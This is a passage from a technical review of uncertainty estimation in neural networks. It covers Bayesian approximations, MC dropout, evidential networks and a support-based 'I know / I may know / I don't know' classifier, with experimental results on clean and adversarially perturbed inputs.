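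In the two-weight model, the weights are far from independent. The training example fixes their sum closely, so if one is too high the other must be too low. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 1/11 and has no way to represent this link:

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.18 |

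The mean-field variance is the same at both inputs, although the exact variance differs by a factor of 21. This error is worse than that of a linear ensemble, which gets the scale wrong but still ranks the inputs correctly. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian has the same error as mean-field. The error may be smaller in deep networks, because even independent weights can produce related outputs after several layers. Farquhar, Smith and Gal argued in 2020 that, for this reason, deep Bayesian networks don't need complex posterior approximations.

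### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, and most networks switch it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network processes the same input T times with different units missing, and the average of the outputs is the prediction. For regression, the variance is

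variance ≈ 1/τ + sample variance of the T outputs

where 1/τ is the noise variance. Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training approximately minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of these thinned networks and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places probabilities directly on functions. The method therefore requires no change to a network that already uses dropout.

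In one demonstration, a digit classifier received 12 images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. It predicted 1 for the first five, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. For the two images classified as 5, the class probabilities from 100 passes varied over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, which would justify asking a person for the label. In another test, networks extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond its last measurement. The uncertainty kept growing with distance in a ReLU network but levelled off in a network with tanh units, whose outputs have a fixed range. The choice of unit thus acts as an assumption about regions without data.

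Uncertainty can also be too low between clusters of data. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), drops each unit half the time and doubles the outputs of those it keeps. The mean and standard deviation of its predictions are both |x|. If the training examples lie near −1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 1 at both clusters and 3 at x = 3, but 0 midway between the clusters, where there are no data.

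The problem affects all ReLU networks with one hidden layer that apply dropout to the hidden units. The output variance is a weighted sum of the units' squared outputs, each of which is a convex function of the input. On a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values, so no choice of weights can make the network more uncertain in the gap than at both ends. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong et al., 2020) proves limits of this kind for dropout and mean-field inference. It also finds that exact inference doesn't have the problem, which means the approximation causes it. Deeper networks can in principle represent high uncertainty in a gap, but in the paper's experiments variational training often failed to produce it.

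The spread from dropout also doesn't necessarily shrink as training data accumulate. Suppose 100 identical units, each dropped half the time, must produce a total output of 1. The squared error is lowest when each active unit contributes about 0.02. The total then has a standard deviation of about 0.1, whether the training set has ten examples or a million. In this model, the spread depends on the dropout rate and the number of units. But Gal and Ghahramani observed that tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after training, so this calculation doesn't show what happens in deeper networks. Gillis and Trappenberg, however, list sensitivity to the dropout rate as one of the method's weaknesses.

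### Sampling the posterior itself

Determining whether a failure comes from the approximation or the model requires something close to the true posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods produce a long series of weight settings whose distribution eventually approaches the posterior. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the relevant samplers need only a function proportional to the posterior, so they don't have to compute the intractable p(D). Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) picks each new setting by simulating a particle sliding over the surface of the log posterior.

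In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, using 512 specialised processors. They wanted a reference for judging methods that need less computation. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data and produced 720 networks from three separate chains. In the table, distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities, averaged over test images. The last column shows accuracy on images with noise, blur and other corruptions.

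| Method | Same predicted class as HMC | Distance from HMC | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Langevin sampling (training with added noise) | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 71.0% |

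The deep ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the reference than mean-field inference did. In the HMC row, one chain differed from the other two on 6% of test images, so the reference itself is not exact, which limits what the comparison can show. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the chains did not mix perfectly in weight space, but they found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions.

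A single chain produced predictions nearly as varied as those of several chains together. This result complicates the view that deep ensembles sample networks from separate basins. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions containing networks with quite different predictions. A normal distribution around one solution would still miss most of such a region, because its shape is irregular.

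### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks predicted better if one sharpened the posterior artificially:

p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) · p(w))^(1/T), with T < 1

At T = 0.5, every training example counts twice, and so does the prior. At T = 1, the ordinary posterior, Wenzel and colleagues' networks did worse than a single network trained in the usual way. If the model were right and the computation accurate, there should be no reason to change the posterior. They suspected that the Gaussian prior on the weights was causing the problem.

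Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect to the likelihood instead. Wenzel's image experiments used data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of each picture. The copies carry some extra information, but the usual likelihood doesn't count them properly, and a lower temperature may partly make up for this. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. In their own test on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. This is good evidence that the effect isn't a general defect of Bayesian inference. But practitioners who rely on augmentation still have to choose a temperature or write down a likelihood that accounts for the copies.

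### Weights that the training data never touch

The table's results on corrupted images are harder to explain away. HMC had the highest accuracy on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for a single MAP network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the failure to weights that the data don't determine. In the standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always zero (black), so the weights attached to them don't affect the likelihood, and their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, every sampled network multiplies that noise by random weights. The noise doesn't affect a MAP network, because the penalty on large weights has pushed the unused ones to zero.

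Averaging over many networks cancels the random contributions in a linear model, but not in a network with ReLU units. A ReLU unit sets negative values to zero, so the average of ReLU(z) for a standard normal z is 0.40, not 0. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a linear relationship that test inputs break, as in the two-weight model, where x₁ always equalled x₂ in training. In one experiment with digits, a Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than guessing on images with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

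It is less clear whether this is a failure of *uncertainty*. The training data don't show what a bright corner means, and a Bayesian network that spreads its probabilities over several digits reflects that. The fault is that the prior doesn't include people's knowledge that the corners don't matter, and better sampling only exposes this fault more fully.

Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior that depends on the training inputs. It gives a small variance to first-layer weights in directions where those inputs don't vary, and it improved accuracy under several kinds of shift. Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem. Sharpening the posterior to T = 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but made other corruptions worse, with little change on average. A drawback of the new prior is that if all plausible networks ignore a direction, they can't disagree about it, so their disagreement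 can't be used to detect when a change in that direction matters.

A broader reply is to choose priors by the functions they imply. A distribution over weights means little by itself, because its effect depends on the architecture. The HMC study of 2021 found accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews for three different weight priors, and concluded that architecture matters more than the details of the weight prior. But those test reviews resembled the training reviews, and the black corners show that the weight prior can matter a great deal once the inputs change. Tran and colleagues (2020) designed a prior for neural networks inspired by Gaussian processes, which let one state directly how smooth or variable a function is likely to be.

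### How far a Bayesian last layer limits confidence

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 along almost any ray away from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that a normal distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this, because the logits and their standard deviation grow at the same rate.

With two classes, let m be the average gap between the logits and v its variance. A standard approximation gives a confidence of

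sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Far along a ray, the activations of the last hidden layer grow roughly in proportion to distance. Scaling them by α multiplies m by α and v by α². For m = 2 and v = 1 at the start, the confidences are:

| α | Trained network alone | With a Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.96 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 0.96 |

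The limit is below 1, as the theorem guarantees, but 0.96 is still far too high for an input that resembles nothing in the training set. With v = 25 instead of 1, the limit would be 0.65. The method's protection therefore depends on the posterior variance, which depends heavily on the prior far from the data. The theorem also covers only the extreme case. If the fixed hidden layers give an unfamiliar image nearly the same activations as a familiar one, the last layer will give both nearly the same prediction.

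### Uncertainty about weights alone

The variance of the weights is sometimes a poor guide to the variance of the predictions. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks with more hidden units than they need. Exchanging units in such a network leaves its function unchanged, and so does splitting one unit's contribution among several. For positive x, a unit with input weight 2 and output weight 2 contributes 4x. Two units can contribute the same total if one has both weights equal to 1, giving x, and the other has both equal to √3, giving 3x. The two arrangements fit the data equally well, and they are equally probable under the usual prior because the sum of squared weights is 8 in both.

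Rügamer proves that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, this freedom remains even with unlimited data. The posterior concentrates on a single function but stays spread over the ways hidden units can share in computing it. Their shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of positive numbers that sum to one. In experiments with data from a network of five hidden units, the variance of the predictions shrank as the training set grew to 16,384 examples, while the total variance of the weights stayed constant. The shares in larger networks closely matched the predicted distribution.

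Rügamer counts the remaining spread as epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't affect individual predictions. It adds nothing to mutual information, because all the networks involved give the same probabilities. It also adds nothing to the linearised Laplace variance J Σ Jᵀ, because a small weight change that leaves the function the same doesn't change the output. The spread can cause errors when someone uses the weights directly. One of Rügamer's tests trained a network on a succession of tasks while restricting changes to the weights that mattered for earlier ones. The extra variance distorted the estimates of which weights these were, and the network changed too little. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory doesn't cover.

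### Evidential networks

Evidential networks avoid sampling by outputting the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities, instead of a single set. With two classes, the parameters (50, 50) and (1, 1) both imply an average probability of 0.5. The distribution for (50, 50) is concentrated near 0.5, as for a coin known to be fair, while (1, 1) makes every probability equally plausible, as for a coin nobody has tossed. The sum of the parameters therefore acts as a count of evidence, and a low count indicates epistemic uncertainty.

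The count is hard to train because the training set contains labels but no correct answers for the amount of evidence. Suppose the labels at some input are evenly split. The log loss, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, is 1 nat for parameters (1, 1) and 0.698 for (50, 50), and it approaches its minimum of 0.693 as the parameters grow. Training on this loss alone would therefore push the evidence towards infinity, however few examples there were.

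A common remedy adds a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution. If the network is flexible enough, the best parameter for class k then has a simple form:

αₖ = 1 + fₖ / λ

where fₖ is the share of class k among the labels at that input. For evenly split labels and λ = 0.1, the answer is (6, 6). Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives (6, 6) after ten examples and (501, 501) after a thousand, but the number of examples doesn't appear in the evidential formula. The network behaves as if it had seen 1/λ examples at every input, and λ is a setting that its designer chose.

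In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) made the general argument that minimising a loss on observed labels does not push a network to represent its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen and colleagues (2024) raised similar doubts in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Gillis and Trappenberg also report that the methods are sensitive to the penalty and tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

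Some variants do better by using other information. Prior networks train on examples from outside the known classes, so they depend on how well those examples represent later unfamiliar inputs. Posterior networks estimate how dense the training examples are around an input's internal representation, and reduce the evidence where the examples are sparse.

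## How does support-based justification check a prediction against the training data?

Support-based justification needs only one trained network and its training examples, without the extra networks of an ensemble or the distribution over weights of a Bayesian method. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) of GE Research, General Electric's laboratory, built the method into what they call an epistemic classifier in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*.

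The work was part of a company programme called Humble AI. According to *Judgment Call* (Guterl, 2019), the programme aimed to let a learned controller run a wind or gas turbine only under the conditions the controller was built for, and to have an older, more predictable algorithm take over outside them. This requires deciding in each case whether to use the learned controller.

Virani and colleagues treat a prediction as a belief of the form "input x is of class y". Following the philosophical theory that knowledge is justified true belief, they also look for a justification. Their epistemic classifier uses the training examples around the input as evidence, whereas engineers usually justify relying on a classifier by its test accuracy. It then labels the prediction "I know" (IK), "I may know" (IMK) or "I don't know" (IDK).

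### Neighbours and their labels

Let hᵢ(x) be the activations that input x produces in layer i. Every training example z has activations hᵢ(z) in the same layer, so one can measure how far apart the two are. A neighbourhood operator Nᵢ is a rule for picking out the training examples that count as close. The support of x in layer i is then

Sᵢ(x) = { f(z) : z ∈ X, hᵢ(z) ∈ Nᵢ(hᵢ(x)) }

where X is the set of training inputs and f(z) is the label of z. In words, the support is the set of labels found among the neighbours. A set lists each label once, so 40 neighbours of class A and one of class B give the support {A, B}, and so would 20 of each.

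Virani and colleagues consider four neighbourhood operators:

| Operator | Which training examples count as neighbours | Can the support be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | All those within distance ε | Yes |
| k nearest | The k closest, however far away they are | No |
| Hybrid H-1 | Those within ε, or the k closest if there are none | No |
| Hybrid H-2 | Those within ε together with the k closest, but none if nothing lies within ε | Yes |

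The k-nearest rule always returns neighbours, even for an input that resembles nothing in the training set. The fixed-radius rule may return none, which is a useful warning, but it uses the same radius where training examples are dense and where they are sparse. Suppose a ball of radius ε contains ten training examples on average in a dense region. In a region a tenth as dense, it contains one on average, and if the examples are scattered at random, it is empty about 37% of the time. A rare but legitimate kind of input would then often look unfamiliar.

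### From support to verdict

The next step combines the supports from the chosen layers into a justification set J(x). If any support is empty, J(x) is empty. Otherwise J(x) is the union of the supports, so a class that appears in a single layer's support is enough to enter it. Writing g(x) for the predicted class, the verdict is

- IK if J(x) = {g(x)},
- IMK if J(x) contains g(x) and at least one other class,
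- IDK if J(x) does not contain g(x).

For a prediction of class A and two layers, the main cases are:

| Support in layer 1 | Support in layer 2 | Justification set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | {A} | {A} | IK |
| {A} | {A, B} | {A, B} | IMK |
| {A} | {B} | {A, B} | IMK |
| {A} | empty | empty | IDK |
| {B} | {B} | {B} | IDK |

The last two rows have the same verdict, IDK, for different reasons. In the fourth row, there are no training examples near the input in layer 2. In the fifth, there are nearby examples in both layers, and all of them contradict the network. An engineer would want to collect labelled examples in the first case, but in the second would suspect that the network is wrong and that B may well be the right answer. Virani and colleagues describe IDK as the verdict for extrapolation, but this fits only the case of an empty support. A user can tell the two cases apart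 by looking at the supports as well as the verdict.

Virani and colleagues believe they were the first to separate overlap from extrapolation for individual predictions of neural networks, but the distinction is much older. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys classifiers that may decline to answer, and divides the reasons for declining into ambiguity and novelty. It cites work on ambiguity from as early as 1958 and on novelty from 1985, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still uses the same two categories. IMK resembles rejection for ambiguity, and IDK with an empty support resembles rejection for novelty.

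The match does not hold for model bias, which Hendrickx and colleagues count as ambiguity. If a classifier with a straight boundary is used on classes separated by a curve, some inputs fall on the wrong side of the boundary, surrounded by training examples of a class other than the one predicted. The epistemic classifier labels these inputs IDK.

The method uses two short algorithms. The first passes the whole training set through the trained network and stores each chosen layer's activations, with their labels, in a ball tree, a data structure that groups nearby points into nested balls so that a search can skip most of them. It then selects ε and k on a held-out validation set. The network's weights don't change, so the check can be added to an existing classifier. The second algorithm runs on each new input. It computes the prediction, extracts the activations, searches each tree for neighbours,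 forms the justification set and compares it with the prediction.

### What the radius does

With one layer and a fixed radius, the whole method reduces to two distances. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The verdict is IK exactly when

a ≤ ε < b

An input is IMK when a and b are both at most ε, and IDK when a is greater than ε. As the radius ε grows, a typical input starts at IDK, becomes IK when the ball reaches the first example of the predicted class, and becomes IMK when it reaches the first example of another class. An input closer to another class, with b < a, never becomes IK.

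At a radius of zero, every verdict is IDK except for inputs whose activations exactly match those of a training example. When the radius is large enough to include the whole training set, every verdict is IMK. The acceptance rate, here the share of IK verdicts, peaks between these extremes, and Virani and colleagues choose the radius that maximises it on the validation set.

Accuracy plays no part in that choice because, in an experiment with two overlapping clouds of artificial points, the accuracy of accepted predictions stayed high whatever the acceptance rate. This may not hold on other data, and checking accuracy on the validation set would take little extra work, since the set is already labelled. The same criterion would also fail for the k-nearest rule. Raising k can only add labels to a support that is never empty, so the acceptance rate is highest at k = 1, the setting with the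 least evidence.

On the artificial clouds, the acceptance rate falls as overlap grows, as it should. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the clouds barely touch and the best radius accepts nearly all points. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it accepts about 44%, because no radius can make labels predictable where the clouds overlap.

### Which layers to use

With several layers, IK requires a ≤ ε < b in every layer, so adding a layer while leaving the rest unchanged can remove IK verdicts but not create them. It can also turn IDK into IMK. Suppose the network predicts A, the first layer's support is {B}, and a new layer's support is {A}. The justification set grows from {B} to {A, B}, and the verdict improves from IDK to IMK even though the layers now contradict each other. Virani and colleagues rank IDK as a higher degree of ignorance than IMK, but that order is hard to defend in this case.

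Each layer needs its own radius because distances change from layer to layer. The paper gives a bound for carrying a radius forward:

εᵢ₊₁ ≤ Lᵢ · √λᵢ · εᵢ

Here √λᵢ is the largest factor by which the layer's weight matrix can stretch any distance (λᵢ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix times its transpose), and Lᵢ is the largest factor for the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. With ReLU, if the matrix stretches distances by a factor of at most 3, two examples 0.5 apart in one layer are at most 1.5 apart in the next, so a radius of 1.5 there keeps all the old neighbours. But most directions stretch by less than the maximum, so the larger ball also includes examples that were not close before, and IMK verdicts become more common. Virani and colleagues suggest tuning all the radii together by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to pick the next setting.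 This is feasible because each trial reuses the same network and trees.

Support-based justification uses layers chosen by hand, usually one to three. If only the output layer is used, an input altered to fool the network will already be among examples of the wrong class. If only the input layer is used, two photographs of the same object can differ in nearly every pixel, and searching through so many dimensions is slow. The recommended choice is therefore one layer nearer the input and one nearer the output, on the reasoning that a successful alteration is unlikely to look consistent in both.

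The experiments follow this advice only loosely. Virani and colleagues never used the input itself. For handwritten digits, they used the logits and the second of two hidden layers. The network computes the logits from that layer with a single matrix, so the two supports are much weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

### One wrong label is enough

A support records which labels occur but not how often, so a single neighbour with a different label has the same effect as a large minority. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong, independently of one another. The chance that all k neighbours of an input have correct labels is then 0.99ᵏ, which is 90% for 10 neighbours, about 60% for 50 and 37% for 100. In a region where every true label is A, an input with 50 neighbours would lose its IK verdict about 40% of the time.

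More data make this worse if the radius stays the same. With ten times as many training examples, the same ball contains about 500, and the chance that all their labels are correct falls below 1%. The same calculation applies if the labels are accurate but class A has a true probability of 0.99 in the region. A prediction of A would be right 99% of the time, but with enough data it would nearly always get IMK. The radius therefore has to shrink as the training set grows, and choosing it by acceptance rate should make it shrink.

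Mislabelled training examples are less of a problem in late layers. A network that has fitted its entire training set, including the wrong labels, has had to move each mislabelled example towards the class on its label. The example is then less likely to be a neighbour of correctly labelled inputs in those layers.

Because the method ignores the counts, one neighbour of the right class is also enough for IK, just as 500 are. H-2 partly guards against this by giving an input IK only if the fixed-radius and k-nearest rules both do, so at least k examples must agree.

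*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) gives two graded scores instead of an all-or-nothing verdict. Both are probabilities computed from the k nearest training examples, one from how far away they are and the other from how mixed their labels are. A user can therefore see whether a low rating comes from missing or conflicting data. In the paper's example, a judge deciding on bail could cite the lack of comparable past cases as a reason to set a prediction aside. But the scores describe only the dataset and ignore what the model predicted. If all the neighbours are close and labelled B but the model predicts A, both scores look reassuring, whereas the epistemic classifier returns IDK.

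### Tests against a softmax threshold

Virani and colleagues tested the method on six datasets: two tables of measurements, two sets of time series, handwritten digits from MNIST, and German traffic signs sorted into eight groups. They compared it with a classifier that abstains when its softmax confidence falls below a threshold. To make the comparison fair, they first found the radius with the highest acceptance rate, then tuned the softmax threshold and k to accept a similar share of unaltered validation inputs. They did not test an ensemble or a Bayesian approximation, so the results don't show how support compares with disagreement.

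On three datasets they also attacked the inputs with the Basic Iterative Method, which changes an input in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss. For the digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell in the table gives the acceptance rate, followed by the accuracy of the accepted predictions.

| Test inputs | Softmax threshold | k nearest | Fixed radius | H-2 |
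|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 62.2%, 99.8% | 67.1%, 99.9% | 59.0%, 99.7% | 49.5%, 99.9% |
| Digits, attacked | 85.1%, 2.6% | 22.2%, 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 46.6%, 100% | 59.5%, 100% | 48.8%, 99.9% | 37.7%, 100% |
| Traffic signs, attacked | 63.1%, 6.4% | 41.4%, 9.9% | 14.0%, 1.5% | 10.2%, 1.8% |
| Synthetic time series, clean | 90.7%, 99.6% | 90.7%, 100% | 89.7%, 100% | 86.3%, 100% |
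| Synthetic time series, attacked | 24.3%, 56.2% | 44.0%, 95.5% | 34.3%, 94.2% | 30.7%, 95.7% |

On clean data, support has no clear advantage. Without any filter, the digit network classifies 96% of test images correctly. Of 10,000 such images, the fixed radius accepts 5,900, about 18 of them wrong, and rejects about 3,700 correctly classified ones. The softmax threshold accepts 6,220, about 12 of them wrong. Anyone who expects only familiar inputs could use the threshold and skip the search.

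The methods differ most on the attacked digits. The softmax threshold accepted 85.1% of them, a larger share than of the clean ones, and almost all of those predictions were wrong. The fixed radius accepted none. H-1, which differs from the fixed radius only where no training example lies within ε, accepted 22.2%, the same share as the k-nearest rule. This suggests that nearly all the attacked images had no neighbours within the radius, and that the fixed radius rejected them because they were far from the training data, not because their neighbours had the wrong labels.

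That explanation also limits the result. The attack was designed to raise the network's loss, not to keep the activations close to those of real examples. An attacker who knew about the check could try to produce activations close to those of training examples from the wrong class. Virani and colleagues left a full treatment of adversarial robustness to a later paper.

On the synthetic time series, the k-nearest rule accepted the predictions for 44% of the attacked series, and 95.5% of those predictions were correct. The softmax threshold accepted fewer, and barely more than half of those were correct. Here the neighbours' labels separated failed attacks from successful ones, which made support more useful than rejecting everything.

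The method performs less well under random noise. On a dataset about the stability of electricity grids, moderate uniform noise cut the fixed radius's acceptance rate to 33.1%, against 77.0% for softmax. The accepted predictions were right 73.8% of the time, hardly more than the 72.1% for softmax. The method detected that the inputs were unusual but did little to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. With noise strong enough to turn many inputs into nonsense, acceptance under the fixed radius fell to 0.1%, while softmax still accepted 93.3%. The true label means little for such inputs, so the only sensible goal is to accept few of them. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the fixed radius still accepted 17.8% of the heavily altered inputs and got half of them wrong.

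Virani and colleagues repeated the three attack experiments with support from the logits alone and concluded that using at least two layers is preferable. The evidence for this is uneven. On attacked time series, adding the second layer raised the accuracy of accepted predictions under the fixed radius from 66.7% to 94.2%. On attacked digits it made no difference, because support from the logits alone was enough to reject every image. On traffic signs it lowered the acceptance of attacked images from 18.6% to 14.0%, but it lowered the acceptance of clean images much more, from 73.7% to 48.8%.

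### The limits that the authors state

Virani and colleagues list five limitations. First, the early layers of a large image network have so many activations that searching for neighbours in them becomes very slow. Second, a large training set takes up a lot of storage. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, but storage grows in proportion to it, because the activations of every training example must remain available after deployment. The researchers suggest approximate search to speed up slow searches.

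The third challenge is that straight-line distance between activations does not necessarily match what people regard as similar, particularly in the input and the early layers. Virani and colleagues consider this more crucial than the first two challenges. Training brings examples of the same class together in the later layers, so distances there are more informative about class, but a misclassified input has already moved toward the wrong class by then. The method therefore needs early layers for independence from the network's errors and later layers for meaningful distances.

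Recent evidence from biology suggests that the problem persists. *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (2026) tested several warning signals on a network that predicts the effects of altering genes, a regression task without class labels. For each signal, it removed the predictions with the highest risk according to that signal and measured the average error on the rest. Removing predictions based on distance to the k nearest training examples reduced the error slightly, but using two other measures of closeness in the network's representation could increase it. This is indirect evidence about classifiers because it concerns distance without labels, but the fixed-radius method also relies on distance without labels when a neighbourhood is empty.

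The fourth limitation is sparse data. When there are few examples or many dimensions, neighbourhoods are empty or too wide to be informative. The last limitation is that the method works only for neural networks. This comes more from how the method was built than from the idea behind it, since any model with a suitable representation of its inputs could supply distances and neighbours.

### Searching in a space built for the purpose

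A second paper from the same laboratory, *Variational Encoder-Based Reliable Classification* (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), addresses the first and third limitations by training a compact representation in which distance should be more meaningful. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short code, here 16 numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from that code. A classifier takes the same code as input. All the parts train together on a loss that adds the classification error, with a weight of 50, to the usual terms for rebuilding the image and keeping the codes in an orderly distribution. The method then uses the k-nearest rule to look for neighbours in this code alone, instead of in the hidden layers.

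Because the autoencoder learned to rebuild training images, a badly rebuilt image is also a sign that the input is unusual. Bhushan and colleagues measure the difference between the image and its reconstruction by the average squared difference between pixels and by an index of structural similarity. If either exceeds its threshold, they add to the justification set an element that matches no class. A prediction that would have been IK then becomes IMK.

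In the original paper, IMK meant overlapping classes and IDK meant extrapolation. The k-nearest rule never produces an empty support, so IDK can now arise only when none of the neighbours has the predicted label. An unfamiliar image with a poor reconstruction gets IMK if its neighbours have that label, so IMK now covers many unfamiliar inputs as well as overlapping classes.

Bhushan and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on images of digits, clothing and traffic signs. Each cell again shows the acceptance rate and the accuracy of accepted predictions.

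| Test inputs | Softmax threshold | Support alone | Reconstruction alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 90.9%, 99.8% | 93.0%, 99.8% | 98.1%, 99.2% | 92.1%, 99.9% |
| Digits, attacked | 60.0%, 5.4% | 43.7%, 18.2% | 18.6%, 48.4% | 7.1%, 79.9% |
| Clothing, clean | 71.5%, 98.7% | 77.9%, 98.3% | 85.3%, 93.4% | 68.7%, 98.5% |
| Clothing, attacked | 67.0%, 0% | 55.0%, 0.2% | 23.8%, 0.3% | 17.9%, 0.3% |
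| Traffic signs, clean | 61.0%, 99.9% | 89.7%, 99.5% | 61.4%, 98.3% | 57.3%, 99.6% |
| Traffic signs, attacked | 85.4%, 0% | 88.5%, 0% | 7.0%, 0% | 6.7%, 0% |

The clearest failure of support in either paper was on the attacked traffic signs. Support alone accepted 88.5% of them, and every accepted prediction was wrong. For traffic signs k was 50, so each accepted image had 50 nearest neighbours that all belonged to the wrong class. The attack had moved the images' codes far into a region occupied by another class. Adding the reconstruction error cut the acceptance rate to 6.7%, but reconstruction alone had already cut it to 7.0%, so support added almost nothing. On the attacked digits, each check caught cases that the other had missed.

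Adding reconstruction to support lowered the acceptance of clean traffic signs from 89.7% to 57.3%, while accuracy rose only from 99.5% to 99.6%. Bhushan and colleagues set each reconstruction threshold at the 70th percentile of the validation images, so 30% of ordinary signs exceed it by design. They also found that harmless noise causes rejections, because the autoencoder's smooth reconstructions differ a good deal from noisy images.

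It is unclear how much of the failure comes from the compact code and how much from the k-nearest rule. In the first paper's traffic-sign experiments, which used other networks, the k-nearest rule accepted 41.4% of attacked images and the fixed radius accepted 14.0%. Bhushan and colleagues did not report results for a fixed radius in the space of codes, though it might have rejected codes far from all training examples.

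Bhushan and colleagues also attacked only the classifier, leaving attacks on the classifier and the reconstruction together to future work. They argue that epistemic classifiers are harder to attack because the search for neighbours has no derivative for an attacker to follow. But an attacker could instead use the distance between an altered image's code and the code of a chosen training example, which does have a derivative. Shrinking that distance would bring the image among the wrong neighbours.

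### Sorting maintenance records

In its most practical test, the method decides which cases go to a person. *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning* (Iyer, Virani and colleagues, 2022) applied it to aircraft mechanics' notes, each of which needs a tag for the system concerned, such as the landing gear. The classifier was a small version of the language model BERT with extra layers on top. The method found each record's k nearest neighbours both in BERT's output and in the layer above it. Records with an IK verdict would be tagged automatically, and the rest would go to a human expert with the neighbours' tags as suggestions.

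With k = 3, the results were:

| Network | Accuracy with no filter | Share with IK | Accuracy on IK |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT as supplied, new top layers only | 80% | 51% | 97% |
| All layers trained on the records | 94% | 83% | 98% |

A better network raised the acceptance rate and kept the accuracy, as one would hope if its representation places records with the same tag closer together. Increasing k from 3 to 10 lowered the acceptance rate and raised the accuracy on IK. From these figures, the fully trained network must have been right on about three quarters of the records it would have passed to an expert. Iyer and colleagues put the accuracy of human tagging at about 90%, so passing these records to experts would bring the total accuracy to about 97%, if the experts do no worse on them than on others. That assumption is doubtful, since notes that are ambiguous for a network may well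 be ambiguous for people.

The study compares the filtered networks only with the same networks unfiltered, not with a softmax threshold, so it shows that the verdicts are useful but not that neighbours are needed to produce them. Iyer and colleagues also know that some of the original tags are wrong, and leave the effect of such errors to later work. A larger gap is that the study doesn't test the method on new kinds of record, which they name as one of the reasons for sending a case to an expert. The k-nearest rule finds three neighbours for any record, however strange, and if all three have the predicted tag in both layers, the verdict is IK. The experiment kept only the eight most common of the dataset's 454 tags, and the roughly 88,000 records it left out would have been a natural test of whether the method detects unfamiliar records.

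## What do the labels of nearby training examples add to a confidence score?

A support leaves out how many neighbours have each label and how close they are. Several methods use this information to give each prediction a graded score instead of one of three verdicts. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) defines the task as computing a trustworthiness score from the trained classifier and its labelled training data.

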